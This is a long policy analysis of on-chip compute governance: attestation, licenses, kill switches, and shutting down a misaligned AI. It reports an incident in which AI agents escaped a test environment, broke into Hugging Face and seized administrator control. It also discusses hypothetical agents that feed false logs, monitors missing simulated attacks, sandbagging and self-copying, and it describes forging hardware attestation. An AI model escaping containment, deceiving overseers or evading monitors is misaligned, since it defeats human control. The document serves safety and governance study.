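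The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and data sent between chips. Nvidia added them for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware. Ansari thinks adapting them would be the cheapest way to meter a chip, but also the weakest against an adversary. He would use them for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate.

They also conflict with confidential computing. Nertney explains that the H100 turns its performance counters off in full confidential mode, because a spy could use them to infer what a customer's program is doing. Nvidia offers a mode for developers that keeps the encryption but makes the counters available. A regulator could ask owners to use that mode, but they would lose some of their privacy.

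Even perfect counters would leave the problem of adding them up. Suppose that 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together they reach 10^25 in

10^25 / (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days.

Each chip has then done 10^21 operations, a ten-thousandth of the threshold, so no single counter reading looks unusual. If the owner leaves 2,000 chips out of the declaration, the reported total is 8 × 10^24 and the model appears exempt. The verifier therefore needs to know which chips worked together. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the connections between chips, which could provide evidence of how a cluster is wired.

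### Recognizing the kind of computation

The most direct way to show that a computation is permitted is to show that it comes from a program on an approved list. This suits version 7, which does one job and changes rarely. But developers of new models constantly edit their training programs, and every edit changes the hash, so somebody has to review the program again. The same training code can also produce a small medical model or a very large general one, depending on the settings and data, so a verifier would need measurements of those too.

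The alternative is to infer the kind of work from its side effects, since training uses chips in characteristic ways. Ansari reports that classifiers using power draw, network traffic, memory traffic and processor activity have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. That result came from data centers that weren't trying to hide their work, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on disguised work. The classifiers also become less accurate when a developer spreads training across several cloud providers.

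A classifier that is 95 percent accurate can also raise mostly false alarms when secret training runs are rare. Suppose that 20 of a data center's 1,000 jobs are secret training runs, and that the classifier is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of job. It will flag 19 of the training runs and 49 of the other 980 jobs, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms will be false. This is reliable enough for choosing which jobs an inspector should look at, but not for stopping chips automatically.

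### From one chip to a data center

Large models need many chips, but confidential computing at first worked with only one. Gu and colleagues found that multi-chip support was disabled in the Hopper release they studied. For servers with eight H100s or H200s, Nvidia offers a mode called Protected PCIe, which puts the eight chips and their four connecting switches into one confidential virtual machine. Attestation covers both the chips and the switches. This mode leaves the traffic between the chips unencrypted to keep them fast.

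Blackwell, the next generation, has circuits that encrypt that traffic at close to full speed. Nvidia supports the feature on servers with up to eight B200 or B300 chips, and a user in the NVIDIA Developer Forums thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* confirmed that it worked on eight B200s. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that the newer Vera Rubin generation protects a whole rack of 72 AI chips.

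The slowdown is small, at least for running finished models. Nvidia tested a model with 397 billion parameters on B300 chips and advertised up to 98 percent of normal performance. Throughput fell by 1 to 7.5 percent across the 14 test settings, and only two settings reached the advertised figure. The test did not cover training.

A leading developer may train on more than 100,000 chips. 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 servers of eight or about 1,400 racks of 72, and each server or rack would produce its own reports. A verifier could check all the reports automatically, but separate reports would not show that the machines had worked on the same training run, or that the owner had declared every machine that took part.

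### Forging the evidence for under $1,000

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company showed that someone who can open the server can easily forge its half of this evidence. They placed a device between a memory module and the server's circuit board and recorded the encrypted data passing through it (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). Intel's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same location into the same scrambled text, so the researchers could match repeated patterns to recover a secret key that Intel processors use for attestation. The machine they took it from still had Intel's highest trust status, and they could use the key to sign false reports about any software.

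The equipment, mostly second-hand, cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier research had put the price of this kind of attack at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the operating system's core, which the server's owner already has but an outside thief might not. A press report quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) said the attack takes three minutes. Two earlier attacks, Wiretap and Battering RAM, had worked on an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, the type in current servers, and also recovered signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server processors.

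The researchers passed Nvidia's check without breaking into an Nvidia chip. They presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own while running work with no protection. In the version 7 example, the owner could combine a real H100's report with a forged processor report that names version 7, while running something else.

The processor makers do not consider this a flaw they must fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that Intel's products are not meant to protect against physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Intel also told the researchers that an update could not fix the memory encryption in existing processors. Nvidia's position is more awkward, because Nertney listed protection against devices on the memory connection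 among the goals of the H100's confidential mode. But Nvidia left encrypting the server's memory to the processor makers, who had never promised to resist such devices.

The makers' position is reasonable for their intended market, where a customer trusts a large cloud company to keep strangers out of its buildings. Chuang and colleagues therefore suggest accepting reports only from processors known to be in secure places, and several blockchain projects have begun to do so. That would also help against a misaligned AI, which would need a person or a robot to open a server. It would do little to stop a cheating government from tampering with servers in its own data center unless foreign inspectors controlled access to them.

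### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware for owners whom the verifier does not trust. The design, known as flexHEG, puts the AI chip, its memory and a second processor, called the guarantee processor, inside a sealed enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside. It can read all the data and instructions that enter or leave, encrypt and sign what goes out, and block work that breaks a rule.

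If sensors in the enclosure detected an attempt to open it, they would wipe the secret keys so that a compromised chip could no longer sign reports. They could also blow many tiny fuses to ruin the AI chip. The circuits for this would be separate from the guarantee processor so that no one could trigger them remotely. Because the memory is also inside the enclosure, an attacker would have to break in before attaching a TEE.fail device.

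FlexHEG could make a license depend on the work as well as the chip. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires a valid license only for computations above a certain size. In practice, the license might permit version 7 on any number of chips and unlicensed training up to 10^23 operations. The process could go like this:

1. The owner submits a job, and each guarantee processor checks whether the program is version 7. If it is, the job runs.
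2. If the program is something else, each guarantee processor counts the operations its chip performs for the job.
3. The guarantee processors exchange signed counts and add them up, taking care to count each operation once.
4. As the total approaches 10^23, they look for a license that covers a larger job. If they find none, they block that job and leave other work alone.

This would avoid the main drawback of Petrie's simpler licenses, which stop a hospital's work along with a secret training run. It would also make the rule enforceable, because the guarantee processor that gathers the evidence can act on it immediately. Firmware updates could change the rules. These updates would be required, perhaps every three months, and a chip that missed one would stop working. Depending on the arrangement, either the chip's owner or a quorum of states could change the rules.

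The design also reduces the need to trust one company. At present, a verifier has to trust that Nvidia destroyed its copies of the identity keys and was honest in listing approved firmware. China would have little reason to take an American company's word for this in a treaty with the United States. Gu and colleagues also found Nvidia's system hard to assess because so much of it is secret. Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole design and let all the parties monitor the factories that make the enclosures and guarantee processors.

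The proposal expresses confidence that some version is feasible, but predicts that early versions will compromise on security and support only simple rules. As of April 2026, Ansari knew of no fabricated version. Ansari also says nobody has published an estimate of how much routing all its traffic through a second processor would slow the chip. The software may be the hardest part. Counting operations is fairly simple, but to enforce a rule about the kind of training, the guarantee processor would have to recognize that training from low-level instructions, even if the owner had disguised it.

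### Keeping the owner's work private

Companies have good reason to resist workload reporting, because the details of how they train a model are among their most valuable secrets. A competitor could learn a lot from the amount of computation, the number of chips and the order of the training stages. O'Gara and colleagues expect companies to worry about such leaks, and warn that governments could use badly designed controls to spy on their citizens and suppress legitimate activities. Nvidia's decision to switch off performance counters in confidential mode suggests that even simple counts can reveal too much.

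The usual solution is to process the details inside the protected hardware and release only a conclusion. In the flexHEG design, guarantee processors would exchange encrypted counts and sign a statement such as "this model took fewer than 10^25 operations". The regulator would learn whether the developer had stayed under the limit, but not the exact total. The same method could produce a signed score on a safety test without revealing the model or its answers.

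However, if the regulator could choose its questions as it went along, each yes-or-no answer about a total could halve the range in which the total might lie. Ten well-chosen questions would shrink that range to about a thousandth of its original size. The parties would therefore have to fix the thresholds in advance and limit the number of questions. Owners would also want to read the guarantee processor's code to check that it releases only the agreed statement.

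These designs work best for questions with precise answers. A much vaguer question is whether a developer has trained a model to do badly on a capability test so that it appears less dangerous. Petrie and colleagues think flexHEG could plausibly help rule this out, but say that doing so while preserving privacy is very difficult. An investigator would probably need to see much of the training process, which is what the developer most wants to hide.

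### An approved model that misbehaves

Attestation has a more basic limit, which is that a chip can pass while running a misaligned AI. Suppose the model in version 7 is misaligned and one day starts using its access to customers' systems to pursue its own aims. The chip is still genuine, its firmware is unchanged, and the program and the model have the same hashes as when the regulator approved them. The amount of computation may also be normal. If the verifier sends a challenge at that moment, the chip will return a correct report and pass.

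A hash can show that two files are identical, but not whether either is safe. If a regulator approved a dangerous model by mistake, attestation would simply confirm that the data center is running that model. More frequent challenges or a stronger enclosure would not help, but better tests before approval might. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could require tests during training and stop the training once a model became too capable. But they say that making such tests reliable against deliberate underperformance is an open problem.

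Attestation is more useful when a misaligned AI changes something the verifier measures. If it altered its own weights, they would no longer match the fingerprint in version 7, and the program would not load them. If it copied itself to another data center and ran under an unapproved program, a chip that required a license for that program could block it. An AI that stayed inside its approved program would pass both checks, so the authority would need other evidence of misbehavior to know it had a reason to stop the chips.

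## Using chip shutdown to halt a misaligned AI

Before anyone can use a chip shutdown against a misaligned AI, somebody has to notice that the AI is misbehaving. Attestation will not reveal this if an approved model is running in an approved program. The full procedure has six steps:

1. **Detect.** Somebody notices that an AI system is acting outside its operators' control.
2. **Attribute.** Investigators establish which model is responsible and who runs it.
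3. **Find the chips.** They work out where each copy is running.
4. **Decide.** Someone with the authority to order a shutdown does so.
5. **Stop.** The copies lose their computing power.
6. **Confirm.** Investigators check that no copy is still running and that none can restart.

An on-chip control shuts down the chips. An expiring license can also remove the need for the authority to find them, and attestation can help confirm that they have stopped. But none of these mechanisms speeds up detection, attribution or the decision to shut the chips down. In the best-documented incident so far, detection and attribution took more than a week.

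### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and looked for material that would help them solve it. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

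| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to unexpected activity by the agents. The on-call team advises that the test can continue. |
| July 5 | A second alert reveals a serious compromise inside OpenAI. Staff take the affected system offline, and testing resumes on July 7. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face cuts off their access on July 13. |
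| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| July 19 | A new alert at OpenAI prompts an investigation. |
| July 20 | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents and starts containing them. |
| July 23 | OpenAI has shut down all known work involving the research model's family. |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from that family. |

Hugging Face detected and contained the attack within about two days, judging by the date it cut off access, which comes from the blogger Dubach's summary of the company's own report. The company could not tell whose AI was behind the attack. It went to the police and published what it knew, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later the two companies compared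 their information and found that they were probably investigating the same incident.

Attribution therefore took a week longer than detection, even though both companies were cooperating and the agents were not trying to frame anyone else. A government might face the same difficulty on a larger scale. In a RAND exercise, participants playing senior US national security officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that proper attribution was a key need in shaping the international response.

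### How much a license would have helped

Suppose that all the chips running OpenAI's research models had carried expiring licenses, and call July 11 day 0. OpenAI traced the attack on day 9. If an authority had then taken one day to decide and stopped issuing renewals, the last chip would have stopped on day

9 + 1 + *L*,

where *L* is the license length in days and nobody holds spare licenses. A seven-day license gives day 17, or July 28. A one-day license gives day 11, or July 22.

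With the one-day license, detecting and tracing the attack takes nine of the 11 days, or 82 percent. With the seven-day license, it takes just over half of the total. Replacing the one-day license with a one-hour license would shorten the total by only 23 hours, while detecting and tracing the attack in two days instead of nine would shorten it by a week.

Neither license would have protected Hugging Face, which had shut the agents out by day 2. The agents attacked over a single weekend, carrying out tens of thousands of automated actions, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A shutdown on day 11 could only have prevented further attacks.

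An earlier start would have made far more difference. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. Scribner's *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since changed its monitoring, and that the company claims the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The table below allows one day for the decision in each case and uses July 10 as the date of the alert that OpenAI says it would now get.

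| Shutdown process starts with | Last chip stops, one-day license | Last chip stops, seven-day license |
|---|---|---|
| The June 27 alert | June 29 | July 5 |
| The July 5 alert | July 7 | July 13 |
| A new-style alert on July 10 | July 12 | July 18 |
| The finding of July 20 | July 22 | July 28 |

If the authority had acted on the June 27 alert, either license would have stopped the chips before the agents reached the internet. But OpenAI could have ended the test that day without any on-chip control. Its staff looked at the evidence and thought a halt was unnecessary, and an outside authority with the same evidence might well have agreed.

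OpenAI's new procedure tries to fix this. According to Scribner, responders must now pause the activity unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes, and the company eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic for severe problems. If alerts do come this early, license length matters much more. After an alert on July 10, the one-day license would have run out during the attack, while the seven-day license would have run out five days after it ended.

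The claim of a day's warning comes from OpenAI itself and concerns an attack the company had already studied in detail. Monitoring may do worse against behavior that nobody has seen before. Scribner also reports that Anthropic, another leading AI developer, tested AI monitors on 40 purpose-built simulated attacks. Half of the attacks went undetected in every one of ten trials, and the monitors caught only eight every time.

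### An AI on its developer's own servers

OpenAI's agents ran on the company's own servers, where an AI is easiest to stop. The developer can end the program, revoke the AI's passwords and access keys, and block access to the model's weights. If the developer rents the servers, the cloud provider can close the developer's account. The building's operator can also turn off the power.

Cutting the power from inside the building should work reliably. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats it as the last resort for data centers under an international agreement, because the operator can disconnect every chip in a facility from a single point.

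Cutting a data center's power from outside is much less dependable. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines what would happen if US authorities tried to stop an AI by disconnecting a data center from the electricity grid. In two recent events, data centers that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. The paper concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly, and that if the companies refused to act, the realistic route to a shutdown would be through the courts.

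A chip license would help in three situations. One is when the AI has taken over the software that runs the data center. On July 19 OpenAI's agents gained administrator control over part of the company's research computing. OpenAI got it back within days, but it might not have done so if the agents had been trying to lock it out. An AI in control of the servers could cancel an order to end a program, whereas it could not sign itself a new license without the authority's key. (It might attack the licensing system in other ways.)

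The license would also help if a developer hesitated to shut down its best model for commercial or legal reasons, because an outside key holder could stop the chips without the developer's cooperation.

Letting licenses expire is also more thorough than searching for individual programs. OpenAI reported its research models shut down on July 23 and found another version running six days later. If the authority had stopped renewing one-day licenses on July 21, that version would have lost its chips by July 22, even though nobody knew it was there. But the authority would have had to stop every research chip that might have been running the model, along with all the other work on those chips. OpenAI avoided most of that disruption by searching for particular programs, but it missed one for six days.

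None of the stopping methods deletes the AI. The model's weights stay in storage, and anyone who restarts the chip can load them again. OpenAI isolated the affected models in restricted storage, removed the copies it could find elsewhere and began changing the encryption keys. An authority would need to see similar work before it renewed the licenses, or the AI could resume where it left off.

### Copies on rented machines

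If an AI has copied itself to rented machines, the cloud provider can usually stop it faster and more precisely than a license authority can. The provider can close the account without affecting other customers. Software companies sell tools that do something similar for individual agents. Scribner describes Salesforce's "Agent Kill Switch", which lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

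These methods work only on accounts that somebody knows about. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which they would fail. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, and begins extracting payments that it presents as consulting fees. It creates new credentials under the firm's own verified billing relationship, so nobody has a full list of its access, and it feeds the firm false logs. The original developer cannot intervene because it controls neither the adapted agent nor the machines.

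Cutting the building's power would stop those machines but also every other tenant's. An on-chip control would be more selective, since the authority could refuse license renewals to only the chips the firm had leased. It could do this even if the data center's operator was unreachable or the provider was in a country whose courts would not help, as long as the chips were covered and the authority knew which ones to refuse.

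Licensing could also keep a misaligned AI off during a legal dispute. At present, the AI would keep running while lawyers argued about whether anyone may stop it. If chips needed a new license every week, the authority could withhold renewal, and the owner would have to go to court to get them running again. But the authority would still need a law that let it refuse. Without one, it would face much the same legal uncertainty that Colgan and colleagues found with electricity. It would probably also renew most licenses automatically, in which case the AI would keep running until somebody intervened.

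Speed is the main disadvantage. A provider that has identified the account can close it in minutes, while a machine that has just renewed a seven-day license may run for another week. The AI could use that time to move. A model with 397 billion parameters, the size Nvidia used to test its encrypted chips, takes up 397 gigabytes if each parameter takes one byte. At one gigabit a second it could copy itself to another data center in

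(397 × 10^9 × 8) / 10^9 = 3,176 seconds,

or about 53 minutes. Colgan and colleagues warn that cutting the power is unlikely to work if the AI can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. The same applies to a license that outlasts the journey, if the AI has somewhere to go where licenses don't matter.

### Copies on chips nobody has located

Closing an account or cutting the power requires knowing which account or building to target. On-chip controls have an advantage over these two methods because an expiring license works without that knowledge. How much disruption it causes depends on what exactly is unknown.

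The authority may not know where some chips are, for example because smugglers took them to a secret data center. It can refuse to license any chip whose owner won't disclose its location. The chips in the secret data center then stop working, while everyone else's keep running. The authority could apply this rule all the time, not only in an emergency.

Alternatively, the authority may know where all the chips are but not which ones the AI is using. The AI could have broken into the servers of a university, a bank and a hundred small companies, all of which renew their licenses honestly. To be sure of stopping it, the authority would have to refuse renewals to everyone who might unknowingly be hosting it, which could mean shutting down every covered chip in the world.

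Using data from the research institute Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of frontier AI chips in the world at 20.2 million. Epoch has identified the facilities that house roughly 3 million of them, about 15 percent. It concentrated on large sites, so a government that searched properly would find more. Epoch has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. A further 1.1 million can be traced only to China, and about 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

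### How many chips would escape the license

No AI chip in use today requires a license of this kind, so all 20.2 million are uncovered. Suppose that from some date every new chip is covered, that the total stock doubles every year and that owners keep their old chips. After *t* years the covered share is

1 − 2^(−*t*).

| Years after the start | All chips (millions) | Covered (millions) | Covered share | Uncovered (millions) |
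|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 0% | 20.2 |
| 1 | 40.4 | 20.2 | 50% | 20.2 |
| 2 | 80.8 | 60.6 | 75% | 20.2 |
| 3 | 161.6 | 141.4 | 87.5% | 20.2 |

The covered share reaches 75 percent in two years, but the number of uncovered chips that a misaligned AI could run on is the same as on the first day. That number falls only if owners retire the old chips or add the control to them. If owners retired a tenth of the remaining old chips each year, 16.4 million would be left after two years.

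The start date also matters, because factories keep making uncovered chips until the control is ready. If the stock doubled every year during the 18 months to four years that CNAS allowed for development, the number of uncovered chips at the start would be

20.2 million × 2^1.5 ≈ 57 million after 18 months, or 20.2 million × 2^4 ≈ 323 million after four years.

Growth may well slow before then, as factories and electricity run short. Slower growth would leave fewer uncovered chips but would make the covered share rise more slowly. If the stock grew by half each year instead of doubling, the covered share would reach only 56 percent after two years.

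With annual doubling, the four further years that Ansari cites for rollout would bring the covered share to 94 percent. The remaining 6 percent would be the 57 to 323 million chips made before the start, minus any retired by then. An authority would gain more from starting a year earlier than from a year of faster rollout at the end, because each year of delay doubles the number of chips it could reach only by retrofitting.

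Retrofitting is therefore more valuable for this purpose than the covered share suggests. If chip makers got Petrie's firmware license onto 90 percent of today's stock, the number of uncovered chips would fall from 20.2 million to about 2 million. The remaining chips would probably include most of the smuggled ones.

### How few chips one copy needs

Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites able to run a model are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites able to produce one. A rough minimum for the number of chips comes from memory, because the chips running a copy together have to hold all its parameters:

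*n* ≥ *P* × *b* / *M*,

where *P* is the number of parameters, *b* the number of bytes that each takes up and *M* the memory of one chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes. The 397-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter needs at least five H100s. It would comfortably fit on a standard server of eight, which leaves room for the data it is working on. A model with a trillion parameters needs at least 13, or in practice two servers with 16 chips. Leading developers mostly keep the size of their best models secret, so some may need several times as many. Newer chips have more memory, which pushes the number down again.

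At 16 chips a copy, the 2 million chips left over after a successful retrofit could run about 126,000 copies of the AI. If the AI could get into only one in a hundred of those chips, it could still run more than 1,000 copies.

Satellite searches would have almost no chance of finding copies of a misaligned AI. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably spot data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A single copy would draw around 16 kilowatts, about as much as two home chargers for electric cars, so a building just under the limit could house more than 600 copies.

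A chip shutdown is therefore unlikely to eliminate every copy of an AI that has already spread, but it could reduce how many copies can run. An AI that drops from a million copies to a thousand can attack fewer targets at once, has less capacity to find new weaknesses, and would struggle to train a more capable successor. That may not be enough, because a thousand copies of a system that is better than the best human hackers could still do a great deal of damage.

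### The cost of stopping everything

Suppose that all 20.2 million chips were covered and that the authority stopped every one of them to catch an AI hidden somewhere among them. If an hour of work on one chip is worth $2, the lost computing costs

20.2 million × 24 × $2 ≈ $970 million a day.

If the AI had 1,000 copies on 16,000 chips, the authority would stop more than 1,200 chips for each one the AI was using. The dollar cost also leaves out most of the harm, which would fall on people who depend on those chips. A hospital that uses AI to read scans, for example, would lose far more than $2 an hour.

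Whether to do it depends on how likely the danger is, how bad it would be and how much of it a shutdown would prevent. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *H* the damage it would cause in dollars, *q* the fraction of the damage that a shutdown would prevent and *C* the cost of the shutdown. Stopping everything is then worthwhile on average if

*p* × *q* × *H* > *C*.

A ten-day halt costs about $10 billion in lost computing. If the authority thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the threat is real, and that a halt would prevent half of the damage, the halt is worth its cost only if the total damage, *H*, would exceed $2 trillion. A credible threat to a large part of humanity would easily exceed that. The extortion scheme that Colgan and colleagues describe would not justify a halt, even if the authority were certain of it, unless it was doing tens of billions of dollars'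 worth of damage. Uncovered chips also weaken the case for a shutdown, because they reduce *q*, the share of damage a halt would prevent, without reducing the cost of stopping the covered chips.

An authority could reduce the disruption from a shutdown by narrowing the search for the AI. It might stop chips in one region, or ask owners to inspect their machines and renew the licenses of those who find nothing. Inspections would go quickly for the 15.7 million chips whose owners are on record, but an AI that feeds its hosts false logs, as in the example from Colgan and colleagues, could go undetected.

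People might also not agree to a shutdown in time. Colgan and colleagues list disagreement about whether an AI is out of control among the reasons that earlier, gentler measures might fail, and note that a capable AI could encourage this disagreement by deceiving or threatening people. The assumption that a decision would take one day looks optimistic for a worldwide shutdown, though a decision about one company's servers may take less time.

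### RAND's assessment of the alternatives

If an AI has spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe, the alternatives to chip shutdown are worse. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND examined three that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center, but thought they would probably be better wherever authorities could identify specific targets.

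The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse that creates high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. A strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometers, so Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The chips might still survive, because a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and large data centers often have similar protection. The electricity grid would be more vulnerable than the chips, and its failure would harm everyone who relies on it. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike.

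Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- The large networks that form the internet's backbone could stop announcing routes to one another. Most of them are probably outside the United States, so Washington could not easily order them all to do it.
- Operators could shut down the 13 root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
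- Workers could disconnect the exchange points and undersea cables that carry the most traffic. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of cables, as well as satellites and private links, so some traffic would always get through.

All three would do severe damage to hospitals, banks and other essential services, and at best they would confine the AI without removing it.

The remaining option is to use other AI systems against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer AI", which would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. He thinks these are more likely to work than the other options, but they are highly speculative. A hunter/killer AI capable of beating the rogue AI might need so much independence that people could lose control of it as well.

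Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not offer an effective solution, so preventing a crisis is all the more important, and governments should plan together before one occurs. He did not assess on-chip controls, but he mentions "alternative hardware-based options" as a subject for future work. Withholding licenses would do far less collateral damage than nuclear explosions and could stop covered chips anywhere. But the licensing system would meet his requirement of short notice only if it had been installed years in advance, and the United States could use it alone only if it controlled enough of the signing keys.

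Licenses could also make some of Vermeer's options more effective. If governments restricted international internet traffic while licenses were running out, the AI would find it harder to move its copies to uncovered chips in time. A hunter/killer AI would need a lot of computing power, and Vermeer thinks its main advantage might be that it could use whole data centers openly, while the rogue AI had to scavenge for machines. An authority could increase that advantage by renewing licenses only for the hunters' data centers. The rogue AI would then have a strong reason to break into those data centers, since they would contain the only covered chips still running.

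## Using chip licenses to enforce an agreement between states

Two states that agree to limit AI development each need verification, a way to find out whether the other is keeping the agreement, and enforcement, a way to stop it if it isn't. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* compares verification to a tax audit, which can reveal last year's cheating, and enforcement to an employer withholding tax from wages, which makes it difficult to cheat in the first place.

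Arms control has mostly relied on detecting violations and punishing them afterward. When North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, other states knew and imposed sanctions, but the sanctions did not stop the program. Chip licenses would enforce an agreement more directly, because a state that lost its rival's approval would also lose the use of its chips.

### An imagined agreement, step by step

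Suppose states A and B ban using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train any AI model, but let owners keep running the models they already have. Every chip in a large cluster needs a new license each week, and a license is valid only if both states sign it.

Nobody has negotiated such an agreement, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that supplies many of the details. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want governments to halt progress toward AI far smarter than people, possibly for decades. The imagined agreement would run as follows:

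1. Both states declare their chips. Within 120 days, each hands over a register of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, with its location and the chips' serial numbers. It updates the register every 90 days.
2. They install the controls and check them. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to the data center. Older chips get a firmware update where possible, and inspectors watch the owner raise the minimum firmware version. Owners keep any remaining old chips in monitored buildings or switch them off.
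3. They set the permitted uses. Owners can run existing models and train small ones freely. Anyone who wants to train a larger model within the limit first submits the code, the data and an estimate of the computation.
4. They issue licenses. Each week, both states sign a license for every declared chip that has passed its checks.
5. They check reports. The chips attest to their firmware and license use, and inspectors rerun a sample of the declared jobs to see whether the results match.
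6. They respond to a suspected breach. If A suspects B, it asks for an explanation, which B has 36 hours to acknowledge and five days to give. If the answer doesn't satisfy A, it stops signing, and B's chips stop as their licenses run out.

The exemption for small clusters does little harm at this limit. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10^24 operations, so they would take 20 years to perform 10^25.

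### Refusing to sign instead of voting to stop

A can carry out the last step alone, which it could not do under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. That treaty's Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, could remotely disable chips if it could not verify compliance, but only by consensus. If either country accused the other, the accused country could veto the shutdown. Either could also block a surprise inspection, which needs consensus too.

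If licenses require consensus, the chips run only while both states keep signing, so either state can stop them by not signing. With a kill switch, the same rule would let a state suspected of cheating block the stop command. This may be the best argument for choosing licenses over kill switches in an agreement between two powers that would never accept being outvoted.

The draft relies on harsher methods against a great power. Any party with credible evidence of a serious breach may take "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centers. The draft cites two precedents: Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the 2025 airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites. Withholding the signature on a chip license is far less likely to start a war than these actions.

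Licenses could also make it harder to leave the agreement. The draft requires a withdrawing state to give a year's notice and to surrender its large clusters or make them permanently inoperable. A government that had decided to race would probably refuse. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest three stronger options, which they left out of the treaty text to keep its deterrents minimal. The first is a pair of kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. The second is to move important AI infrastructure to third countries, where other states could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. The third is a license that several states must approve, so that the remaining members could halt the chips of a state that left.

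### Eight proposals compared

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight published proposals. Four are plans for an agreement to limit training: the treaty by Scher and colleagues, the global pause button, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023). Aguirre would also cap how fast an AI system may compute, starting at 10^20 operations per second.

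The remaining four mainly study how states could check on one another. They are *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), and reports by Ben Harack and colleagues (2025) and Akash Wasil and colleagues (2024).

| Proposal | Training limit (operations) | Kill switch | Firmware license | On-site inspectors |
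|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | Yes | No | No |
| Scher and Thiergart | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harack and colleagues | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | None | No | No | Yes |
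| Wasil and colleagues | None | No | No | Yes |

Four proposals include kill switches and three include firmware licenses. All four plans that set a limit include at least one of these, compared with two of the four verification studies. This makes sense because an author who proposes a limit has to explain what happens when someone breaks it.

The table shows what the authors mention, which is often more than they rely on. Scher and colleagues have a "yes" for kill switches, although their treaty lists remote deactivation only as one possible method, and a "no" for licenses, although their commentary discusses them. Scher and Thiergart have a "yes" for both, but their report lists up to a hundred measures and does not cover enforcement.

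### Why inspectors come first

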